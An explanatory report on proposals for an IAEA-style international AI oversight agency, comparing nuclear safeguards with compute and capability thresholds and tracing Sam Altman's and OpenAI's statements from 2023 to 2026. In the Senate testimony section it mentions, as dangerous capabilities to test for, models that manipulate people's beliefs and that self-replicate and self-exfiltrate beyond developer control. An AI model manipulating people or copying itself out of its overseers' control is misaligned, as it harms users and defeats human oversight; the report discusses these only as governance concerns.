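# When advocates of an IAEA-style AI agency said oversight becomes necessary

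## What the nuclear agency does, and what a threshold for AI would set off

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system, promotes civilian uses of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Since 2023, several prominent people have proposed a similar agency for artificial intelligence, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. The leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also proposed one in 2023, for systems far beyond those that existed then.

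An IAEA-style agency for AI would be an international body with authority to inspect AI developers, require audits and restrict systems. Most of its advocates wanted this oversight to begin at a threshold, or trigger, usually some future level of ability or computing power, rather than apply to all AI at once. What crossing the threshold would set off depends on how far the nuclear comparison holds, and the IAEA has narrower powers than one might expect from its reputation.

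### From the first bomb to the treaty

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 and presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations a year later. The plan would have given an international organisation control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities, but it failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports explanations for the failure that include Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty and a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) dates the failed attempts at international control to 1946–48 and the agency's founding to more than ten years after the idea first arose.

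The agency that was eventually created had a milder purpose. President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953. According to the IAEA's chronology (2016), 81 nations approved its Statute on 23 October 1956, and the Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957. The Statute let the agency apply safeguards, its term for verification measures, to projects it had assisted and to arrangements where the parties asked for them. The earliest guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as Belfield (2025) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

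The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, created a general duty to accept inspectors. Its Article III requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). The agency was therefore set up twelve years after the first bomb, and the treaty that gave it most of its reach took effect thirteen years later. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that widens inspectors' access, followed in 1997, after undeclared nuclear activities were discovered in states that already had comprehensive safeguards.

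Belfield thinks comparable institutions for AI may also need "years or decades", but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says AI capabilities are growing at a pace that leaves less time than the nuclear precedent took. If an AI agency's inspections are to start when AI reaches a future threshold, governments have to begin negotiating well before then.

The treaty also left states with unequal duties. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept safeguards under voluntary offers, in which the agency selects facilities from a list the state has drawn up. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the agency works under agreements limited to specified items, as Nuclear Engineering International reports in *Safeguards strengthened across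 190 states in 2024*. American and Chinese companies build the leading AI models, and the IAEA's rights in both countries are among the weakest it has anywhere. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would have less access to those companies than to developers in most other countries, even though they are the ones its advocates most want it to inspect.

### What inspectors count

IAEA safeguards are based on accounting for nuclear material. A state declares how much it holds and where, and inspectors measure the material and compare it with the records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how seals and cameras guard against tampering between visits. Inspectors also use environmental samples and satellite images to look for material the state has not declared. The IAEA acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that it can offer "credible assurances" but that absolute assurance is impossible.

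This bookkeeping uses a unit called the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The glossary also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. Most of the quantities for uranium refer to uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates.

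| Material | One significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The figures allow for losses in processing, and they differ from critical masses, the amounts that sustain a chain reaction. The significant quantity is a planning figure. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, corrects the common description of it as the minimum needed for a bomb. It still gives everyone a common way to measure stockpiles. Iran's last verified stockpile, for instance, included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would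 contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. That fits the warning by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, that the stock could yield as many as ten bombs.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the full procedures start once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Ore in a mine falls outside them, and a state may request exemptions for small amounts. The significant quantity determines how large a diversion inspectors must be able to rule out, not when safeguards begin. A threshold for AI oversight is more like the purity rule, since it determines whether inspection applies at all. Proposals that use the nuclear analogy therefore need one figure for where oversight starts and another for how much an inspector can acceptably miss.

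### When a state refuses inspectors

For material under safeguards, the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors broad access on paper, "at all times to all places and data" and to the people who handle the material. The agency's remedies for refusal are much weaker. Its 35-state Board of Governors calls on the offending state to comply and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment supplied, and the agency can suspend the state's membership privileges.

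The IAEA cannot force its way into a site, seize a state's own uranium, close a plant or impose economic sanctions. States can also withdraw from the NPT on 90 days' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The current test is Iran, which the Board found in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities a day later, the United States followed, and inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since. The Board needed a separate resolution to report the breach to the Security Council, as The Express Tribune (2026) explained, and passed it only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), thought the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China, which both hold vetoes there, had voted against the resolution.

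Iran's government says that circumstances prevent inspections. Its ambassador to the agency called safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran added in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats of further attack. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no technical obstacle remains and that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the enriched uranium for a year and a half, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The only inspections in Iran in the preceding quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

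A war makes this an extreme case, and referral has had more effect in the past. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed sanctions when it did not. Non-compliance findings are also rare. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre, counted six up to that year. Belfield, who favours an AI agency on this model, argues that most assessments judge the IAEA a success at building agreement on safeguards and catching violations. The record supports him on detection, but enforcement depends on the permanent members of the Security Council agreeing. An AI agency that referred cases the same way would send a complaint about an American or Chinese developer to a council where that developer's government has a veto.

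### What could stand in for uranium

AI inspectors would have no agreed equivalent of the 25 kilograms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas a test of an AI model can show that it has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Checking what a very capable model can do may also require comparable capability, a problem that inspectors of uranium do not face.

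Belfield replies that building such models is a physical process even if the product is software. Training a leading model takes costly chips and a great deal of electricity, and the supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* accepts that chips can be counted, but points out that they emit no radiation for a border detector to pick up and that anyone who obtains a finished model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can copy them without limit.

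Belfield's argument carries weight for the training stage, though he acknowledges that it assumes progress will continue to come largely from more computing power. Even on that assumption, a count of chips shows how much computation a developer could carry out but not what the resulting model can do. Physics fixes the relation between kilograms of uranium-235 and a bomb, whereas the relation between computation and danger shifts from year to year as training methods improve.

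### Compute triggers, capability triggers and frontier models

One of the two main types of AI threshold is a compute trigger, which is based on the amount or cost of the computing used to train a model. The amount is usually measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs, added up over the whole training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required reports at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much.

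A capability trigger is based on what a model can do, as shown by tests or events. Several developers use such triggers in their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, each of which ties stronger security and deployment controls to defined capabilities. The companies have no common threshold for what counts as dangerous.

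The choice between a compute threshold and a capability threshold depends largely on timing. A developer knows roughly how much computing it plans to use, so a compute threshold can apply before training starts. Abilities often become known only after training, or even after release, and by then someone may have stolen or misused the model. Belfield says this is why governments turned to compute, but grants that capability would be the more direct measure. Both types also set a sharp cutoff for risks that mostly rise gradually, a compromise that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes as unavoidable in any threshold.

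Many proposals avoid both types of number and refer to "frontier" AI. The term broadly means the most capable models at a given time, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses it for a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes both models and whole systems that are no more than a year behind the best. Belfield means the largest models yet by training compute that may also endanger national security, which would exclude a small, high-performing model. Under the definitions based on relative performance, some model is always at the frontier, and a model can drop out of scope without becoming any safer. A call to inspect "frontier models" therefore identifies whom to inspect without specifying the level of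 danger at which inspection becomes necessary.

### Four questions for any threshold

Four questions show how much someone commits to by proposing a threshold. Nuclear safeguards settle all four for a stock of highly enriched uranium.

1. What is the measure? For the uranium, it is the mass of uranium-235.
2. At what value? One significant quantity is 25 kg.
3. Who judges? Inspectors measure and report; the Board of Governors votes on whether the state has complied.
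4. What follows? After a finding of non-compliance, the Board demands a remedy and notifies the Security Council.

Suppose a minister says that an international agency should inspect AI developers "once a model can do a month of an engineer's work". This is a capability trigger, and it seems to be measured by the length of job a model can complete. But the minister has not said whether the work is software or bridge design, or whether a person may step in when the model gets stuck.

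Suppose everyone agrees that the threshold refers to software tasks done without help. Testers assemble 100 tasks that would each take a skilled engineer a month, and the model finishes 46. It has reached the threshold if the minister meant "can sometimes do", but not if the minister meant "usually can". The threshold needs both a task length and a success rate, and the statement gave only the length.

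The result can also depend on who runs the test. Suppose the developer counted the 46 after allowing one attempt per task, while an outside institute allows three attempts and counts 58. If the pass mark is 50, the company comes under the agency's oversight by the institute's test but not by its own. Someone needs the authority to choose between the two procedures, preferably someone who is not subject to the inspections.

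The proposal is vaguest about what would follow once the threshold is crossed. "Inspect" might mean reading test records, visiting data centres or holding back a release until the inspectors are satisfied. The minister has also not said what happens if a developer refuses to let inspectors in, which is where the IAEA's experience is least encouraging.

A complete version of the threshold would run roughly as follows. The agency keeps its own secret set of 100 month-long software tasks. When a model finishes at least 50 of them unaided at the first attempt, the agency's testers certify the result. The developer must then admit inspectors and may not release the model without the agency's approval. Member states cut off chip supplies to a developer that refuses. Every clause is open to objection, but one could establish, on a given date, whether a given model had met the threshold. If the minister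 had instead said "any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP", the measure and the value would have been clear, but not who would judge whether a run had crossed the line or what would happen if it had.

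## Altman and OpenAI, 2023 to 2025: oversight for systems far beyond today's

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised the nuclear comparison in the US Senate on 16 May 2023, less than six months after his company released ChatGPT. Six days later, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a fuller version of the idea on OpenAI's website. They thought that an international authority would probably have to inspect the most powerful AI of the future, but that such inspection was not appropriate for the AI of 2023. Over the next two and a half years, Altman and OpenAI described the line between AI that would need this oversight and AI that would not in several different ways.

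### The post of 22 May 2023

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) concerns systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it "conceivable" that within ten years (by May 2033) AI would surpass experts in most fields and match the output of "one of today's largest corporations". They did not make this scenario the condition for inspection.

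Their proposal begins, "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". This wording leaves open whether the world will need the agency ("likely") and when ("eventually"). They tied neither word to a date or event.

"Governance of superintelligence" proposed that the agency cover "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". An "effort" is a project rather than a finished model, so inspectors could arrive while a developer was still training. They would have to, since an agency that waited for a superintelligence to exist would be too late to prevent the harm. The threshold must therefore be below superintelligence, but the post gives no figure for it and does not say whether it would measure capability or compute. The choice could change which projects are covered, since a developer with an unusually efficient training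 method might cross a capability threshold while staying well under a compute threshold.

"Governance of superintelligence" was more specific about the authority's powers. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely a developer deployed a system and set the level of security around it. The ability to limit the sale of a civilian product would give it more power than the IAEA, which cannot close a civilian reactor. The post leaves out what would happen if a company or its government refused to comply.

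"Governance of superintelligence" also suggested that leading developers could coordinate by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with the backing of a new organisation of this kind. This would need a finer measure than a threshold does, because testers would have to determine how much more capable this year's best system is than last year's, not only whether a system is above or below one point.

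"Governance of superintelligence" proposed reaching the agency in three steps. Companies could first voluntarily adopt some of its likely requirements, individual countries could then impose them, and the international body would come last. The first two steps could begin before any threshold was reached, which makes the time needed to set up an international agency less of a problem. The post gave no dates for the steps and named no country that should go first.

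They also wanted the agency to work only on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and to let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. They thought companies and open-source projects should remain free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They considered the systems of 2023 exempt, judging their risks to be "commensurate with other Internet technologies". The systems that worried them would have "power beyond any technology yet created".

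Those two descriptions leave a wide range of systems between them. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was clearly exempt, and a machine that could run a large corporation was clearly covered, but the post does not specify whether oversight would apply to a model that could do a week of a programmer's work. Altman suggested how few systems he had in mind in an interview with the HKS Student Policy Review, published at Harvard's Kennedy School, when he imagined someone owning "1 of the 10 systems in the world that is over this threshold" and receiving the equivalent of weapons inspectors.

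### The case for a high threshold

Governments usually regulate a product after it has hurt people and they have learned how to regulate it. OpenAI's leaders argued that a technology that might threaten human survival needs inspectors in place before it causes harm. They wanted to reserve this oversight for systems far more capable than those of 2023. Applying the same controls to a 2023 chatbot, they argued, would burden small firms, researchers and open-source projects while addressing risks that existing institutions could handle. It would also "water down the focus" on the systems that matter most. On this view, a high threshold makes strict oversight possible by concentrating inspectors' attention and political effort on a few projects.

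The small number of projects also makes the plan more practical. Altman told the senators that only a few companies could train the most advanced models because of the resources required. He thought the limited supply of competitive chips and American power over the companies involved could let the United States set standards that other countries would have to join. The post adds that tracking computing and energy use "could go a long way".

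Altman also argued for leaving early systems alone because releasing them while they were still weak gave the public and governments time to find their limits and work out what rules were needed. He thought that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly. He and his co-authors thought that stopping development altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. They proposed inspecting systems above a threshold instead of banning development or leaving it all unregulated.

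Others at the hearing disputed parts of this. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, with the strictest rules for high-risk uses such as elections, however capable the model. Altman conceded that a smaller model could still cause great harm. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, doubted that an agency could keep up. He warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough scientific expertise, and he counted the IAEA among agencies with failures on their record. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favoured an international agency, feared that large companies would shape the rules to keep out small ones. Altman had just raised a related worry, saying that regulatory pressure should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

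Blumenthal's objection is the hardest to answer, because a high threshold strengthens it. The more powerful a system must be before inspectors see it, the less practice they will have had when they first face a dangerous one. The post's first two steps are meant to provide that practice. If companies and national governments skipped them, the international agency would have no experience when it inspected its first system, which would be the most capable AI yet built.

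### What Altman told the Senate in May 2023

Altman mainly proposed to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the United States license AI models. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush version published the same day, he suggested licensing and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities". In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he used the phrase "a crucial threshold of capabilities" and also asked policymakers to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms".

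When Senator Dick Durbin asked how any American regulator could deal with AI built abroad, Altman answered that the United States should act first, but that only something global would be effective. He cited the nuclear agency as a precedent, saying, "We've done it before with the IAEA." He told Senator Lindsey Graham that oversight need not come from a world organisation, provided that some set of controls had global effect.

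Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where the threshold would lie. Altman said the easiest method would be a limit on the computing used for a model, which regulators would have to move up or down as training methods changed. He preferred capability thresholds, which he thought harder to write but more accurate. Asked which capabilities, he first offered to follow up later. Ossoff told him to "opine" anyway, and Altman named two:

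- a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence" a person's behaviour or beliefs, which he called a good threshold;
- a model that could "help create novel biological agents", which he called a great one.

Altman mentioned self-replication again in a separate answer, this time as something to test models for. Senator John Kennedy had asked what he would do if he were in charge. Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, write safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, and require audits by independent experts. His example of such a test was whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". A model self-exfiltrates when it copies itself out of its developer's control. The quoted phrase is garbled in the rush transcript but clear in DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*.

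Under Altman's scheme, a developer would come under the agency's oversight if its models were skilled at persuasion or biology. The self-replication test would apply to models already under oversight, and a model that failed it would be kept off the market.

Altman's testimony at the hearing left the persuasion threshold unclear. He told Ossoff that existing systems could already influence people in obvious and subtle ways, and told Senator Josh Hawley that their ability to manipulate and persuade people was among his greatest concerns. If the threshold is read literally, GPT-4 had met it before he proposed it. Yet he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". These statements are consistent only if he meant persuasion stronger than GPT-4's, and a regulator would need a figure for how much stronger. Suppose one model shifts people's answers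 on a 100-point opinion scale by 2 points in a short conversation, and a later model shifts them by 10. A regulator could not tell from anything Altman said whether the second model needs a licence. The biological threshold has the same gap, because a textbook can also help someone create a biological agent, and he did not say how much more help than that would count.

Altman gave yet another threshold in his answer to Hirono. He thought the licensing scheme would become necessary "as we head towards artificial general intelligence", which he said might take a long time. By OpenAI's own definitions, AGI comes before the superintelligence discussed in the post. However, the Senate proposal was for a national licence, while the post proposed an international authority. Since countries would act first under the post's plan, a lower threshold for the national scheme would make sense.

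Altman proposed a lower standard still in his *Questions for the Record* (2023), written replies to the senators dated 22 June. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". This test is relative, so the next model clearly better than GPT-4 would meet it, whether or not AGI was near. It resembles the internal practice he described in the same document, in which an OpenAI safety board gave extra scrutiny to models likely to go well beyond anything the company had released. He acknowledged that "precisely how to define such models" remained an open question. When Kennedy asked for the list of dangerous-capability tests, Altman sent the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's account of the risks it had investigated in that model.

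Altman wanted a threshold rather than a fixed date. When Hawley asked him about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Altman thought its framing was wrong because nobody had said what would happen after the six months. He wanted tests and safety standards instead of a "calendar clock pause". He expected that developers would at some point find something they did not understand and have to stop, but he had seen no reason to stop yet.

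### 2024: ten billion dollars, or a hundred

Altman repeated the call for an IAEA-like body at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2024, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI CEO warns that 'societal misalignments' could make AI dangerous*. He said the danger that kept him awake was "very subtle societal misalignments". A threshold is harder to set for this danger than for a bioweapon, because it would arise from many people using AI in ordinary ways and no test of a single model would reveal it.

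He was more concrete on the All-In podcast on 10 May 2024. According to Swell AI's automated *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he expected a time "in the not super distant future" when frontier systems would be "capable of causing significant global harm". He wanted an international agency to examine these most powerful systems and ensure reasonable safety testing. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says an international agency should monitor the 'most powerful'* (2024) reported the same call three days later.

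One of the hosts objected that such rules would favour rich companies over start-ups. Altman replied that the agency could look only at models trained on computers costing "more than 10 billion or more than 100 billion or whatever dollars". He said he would accept such a threshold because it would not burden start-ups. These rough figures are the only numbers in his statements discussed here. He gave them in response to a concern about fairness, and did not claim that a model becomes dangerous once its computer costs $10 billion.

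Hardware cost is also an unusual measure because it reflects the price of the machine rather than the cost of the training run or the amount of computation used. A company that trained a small, harmless model on a $10 billion computer could fall under the rule. And if the price of computing halved, a $5 billion machine could do what a $10 billion machine had done before, so its owner could train an equally powerful model without inspection. A trigger measured in FLOP avoids both problems, though it has others.

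Later in the conversation, Altman named two capabilities that would trigger oversight: recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, and "autonomously designing and deploying a bio weapon". Technical capability would be enough, even if nobody intended to use the model that way. He wanted international safety testing for models with "a reasonable chance" of posing such a threat, and he did not think GPT-4 posed a material one.

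That phrase suits the limits of AI testing because it lets an agency act on a reasonable chance of danger, without waiting for proof that might come too late or never. But someone has to estimate that chance before testing begins, and the developer will usually know the most about the model and have the most to lose from the estimate.

Altman also described the agency's work more narrowly than in 2023. He compared it to certifying an aircraft, where inspectors test the plane's safety. He called many of the proposals to have officials audit a company's source code and model weights "crazy". He preferred an agency to detailed legislation because AI changes so quickly that "in 12 months it will all be written wrong". He said he was very nervous about regulatory overreach, though he thought doing too little would also be a mistake.

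### May 2025: government approval would be "disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his written testimony, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029, less than four years after the hearing. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it loosely as a system that handles increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Two years earlier he had told Hirono that licensing would become necessary on the way to AGI, but the 2025 written testimony proposes neither a licence nor an international agency. Its main request is for infrastructure, such as the $500 billion Stargate project. That sum is five times the higher of his two podcast figures, though it covers AI infrastructure in general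 rather than one training computer.

His best-known answer that day was to Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, who asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He said American companies needed computing, data and freedom to do research, and that if rules held them back, foreign customers would turn to other suppliers. He was nervous about "standards being set too early", but did not mind a government body adopting standards that industry had worked out.

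When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no and that "some policy is good". But he added that, having learned more about how the world works, he was "more afraid that it could go too far". He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense to him. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed its standards institute, NIST, to support work on AI standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records that the other three said yes, while Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful".

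Commentators quickly compared this with 2023. Lima-Strong called the hearing a notable shift in posture for Altman and other executives. Fortune (2025) compared it with his earlier proposal for a federal licensing agency and noted that the event was "all about the geopolitical stakes". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who thought Altman had switched his position, probably to represent his business and fit in with the mood.

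The exact question matters for judging how much Altman's position had changed. In Lima-Strong's summary, Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their own systems before release, but Cruz had asked about government approval. Cruz also described a "heavy-handed" process for AI in general, whereas the 2023 licence was for models above a threshold, so a person could consistently oppose Cruz's process and support the licence. But Altman did not draw that distinction in his reply, and he made no exception for exceptionally powerful future systems.

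### November 2025: slowing down near self-improvement

In an unsigned post on 6 November 2025, *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and wrote that nobody should deploy such a system without being able to control it. It hoped that safety research would inform global decisions, including "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI approached recursive self-improvement.

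This is a weaker commitment than the one from 2023. In the earlier post, a project that crossed the threshold "will need to be subject to" an international authority. In the later one, getting close to self-improvement would raise the question of whether to slow down, and the field might decide not to. OpenAI wrote that the best systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%", and it expected them to handle tasks that take a person days or weeks "soon". It did not say how it arrived at the 80%, or when the discussion about slowing down should start.

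OpenAI also described two scenarios for government's role. In the first, AI might develop like earlier technologies, and ordinary policy would work. The company put AI "at around today's capability levels" in this scenario and wanted minimal new rules for most developers and nearly all uses. In the second, superintelligence might arrive and spread faster than any earlier technology. OpenAI did not expect typical regulation "to be able to do much" in that case, and thought companies would probably need to work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

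The second case has a different trigger, speed, which depends on how quickly companies and the public adopt a technology as well as on what a model can do. A laboratory test therefore could not settle whether that case had arrived. OpenAI's post also did not propose an international authority to carry out inspections or restrict deployment, though cooperation among national agencies could lead to one. The company's 2026 proposals made self-improvement central again and included several designs for an international body.

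### How the statements answer the four questions

| Statement | What is the measure? | At what value? | Who judges? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 22 May 2023 | Capability, or resources such as compute | Not given | Not stated | Inspection, audits, safety tests, limits on deployment, security rules |
| Altman in the Senate, 16 May 2023 (Hendrix) | Compute, or preferably abilities such as persuasion and help with biological agents | Not given; left to lawmakers | A US agency, with independent auditors checking compliance | A licence that the agency can withdraw |
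| Altman's written replies, 22 June 2023 | Capability compared with models already shown to be safe | Anything likely to be more capable | Not stated | Registration, disclosure and licensing |
| Altman on All-In, 10 May 2024 (Swell AI) | Price of the training computer; ability to self-improve or to make and use a bioweapon | $10 billion, $100 billion "or whatever"; "a reasonable chance" | Not stated | International safety tests of what the model produces |
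| Altman in the Senate, 8 May 2025 (Lima-Strong) | No threshold proposed | None | Industry devises standards, which government may adopt | "Some policy", not specified |
| OpenAI, 6 November 2025 | Closeness to recursive self-improvement | Not given | Not stated | A possible slowdown across the field |

The "who judges" column matters most for a company in OpenAI's position, because a developer is the first to learn its training budgets, its internal test results and the share of its research that AI performs, and it can keep them to itself. OpenAI could be the only organisation to know that it had met any of the capability triggers in the table. The June 2023 replies supported mandatory disclosure for this reason, to give policymakers "the necessary visibility". In November 2025, OpenAI recommended ongoing reports from developers and governments on AI's effects, but outsiders could not learn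 from reports on jobs and daily life how close a laboratory was to self-improving AI.

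## OpenAI in 2026: self-improving AI as the condition, and several designs for the body

Altman returned to the nuclear comparison in February 2026, nine months after telling the US Senate that a heavy-handed approval process for AI would be disastrous. By the end of November, he and his OpenAI colleagues had proposed a federal testing office, an international organisation able to slow AI development, a US-led forum, technical standards and an agreement among AI companies. Several of these proposals depend on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the condition OpenAI had named in November 2025, but the company used the term in more than one sense.

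### New Delhi, February: "something like the IAEA"

Altman told the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February that "we expect the world may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally. He especially wanted it to be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026).

The headline *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) conveys more urgency than Altman attached to the agency. In the transcript, he said the world obviously and "urgently" needs regulation and safeguards in general, but only that it "may" need an international body.

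Altman named no threshold for the agency. Earlier in the speech he said that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He added that a superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive. He did not connect these forecasts to the agency, though a listener could infer that it should exist by the time they came true.

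A body like the IAEA is also an odd choice for rapid response. The IAEA's Board took months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it in non-compliance. To act within days, an agency would need its members to delegate authority to it in advance, and Altman did not say whether they should. He did not mention inspections, audits or limits on deployment, the powers he and his co-founders had listed in 2023.

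### June: a testing office at home, and a brake abroad

OpenAI's next proposal was mainly domestic. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a blueprint for a federal law, describes "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". OpenAI used the term there to mean AI development that AI itself accelerates. It thought RSI might be the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade, and acknowledged that policymakers had no reliable way to measure progress towards it.

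The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a federal office that already tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. The blueprint would make it a permanent institution. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate those models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments".

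If CAISI found that a new model gave substantial help with designing a pathogen and advised the developer to add stronger filters, the developer could still release the model without them, as long as it published CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without an evaluation.

OpenAI defended these limits by arguing that a new institution should take on duties gradually, as it gains people and credibility, and that several sources of expertise are better than one gatekeeper. The drawback is that CAISI could do little except embarrass a developer that met its reporting duties but ignored the advice.

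A check before release would also miss much of what matters about self-improvement, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research for months without selling it. OpenAI therefore wanted outside organisations, certified by CAISI, to periodically assess developers' progress towards RSI, their internal use of powerful models and their security. The requirement would apply above "specified capability thresholds", which the blueprint leaves others to set.

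Internationally, OpenAI suggested building on the network of national AI safety institutes. The network could support coordinated action "if additional safeguards become necessary" and could eventually help governments judge whether countries were carrying out agreed safeguards, a task close to what the IAEA does. OpenAI did not say what finding about RSI would make the extra safeguards necessary. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the American lead, a policy that may leave China reluctant to open its laboratories to foreign assessors.

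The next day, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda that lists "international governance bodies" among the more ambitious ideas policymakers should begin to consider. These bodies would help countries coordinate on risks, safeguards and security incidents.

Five days later, OpenAI's leaders proposed a much bigger role for such a body. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One purpose would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety, alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and society's resilience could keep pace.

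Unlike a capability threshold, "when needed" depends on how well people have prepared for what AI can do. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in most banking software. The organisation would have little cause to slow anyone down if the banks had already used similar models to repair their systems, but good cause if they had not, even though the model's test scores would be the same. The organisation would therefore have to examine the banks as well as the AI company.

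Altman and Pachocki expected that within a few years, AI research done by AI would determine the pace of progress. OpenAI's first goal was to build an automated AI researcher, and the company believed that by March 2028 AI systems might do a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff. Altman and Pachocki argued that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it quickly enough.

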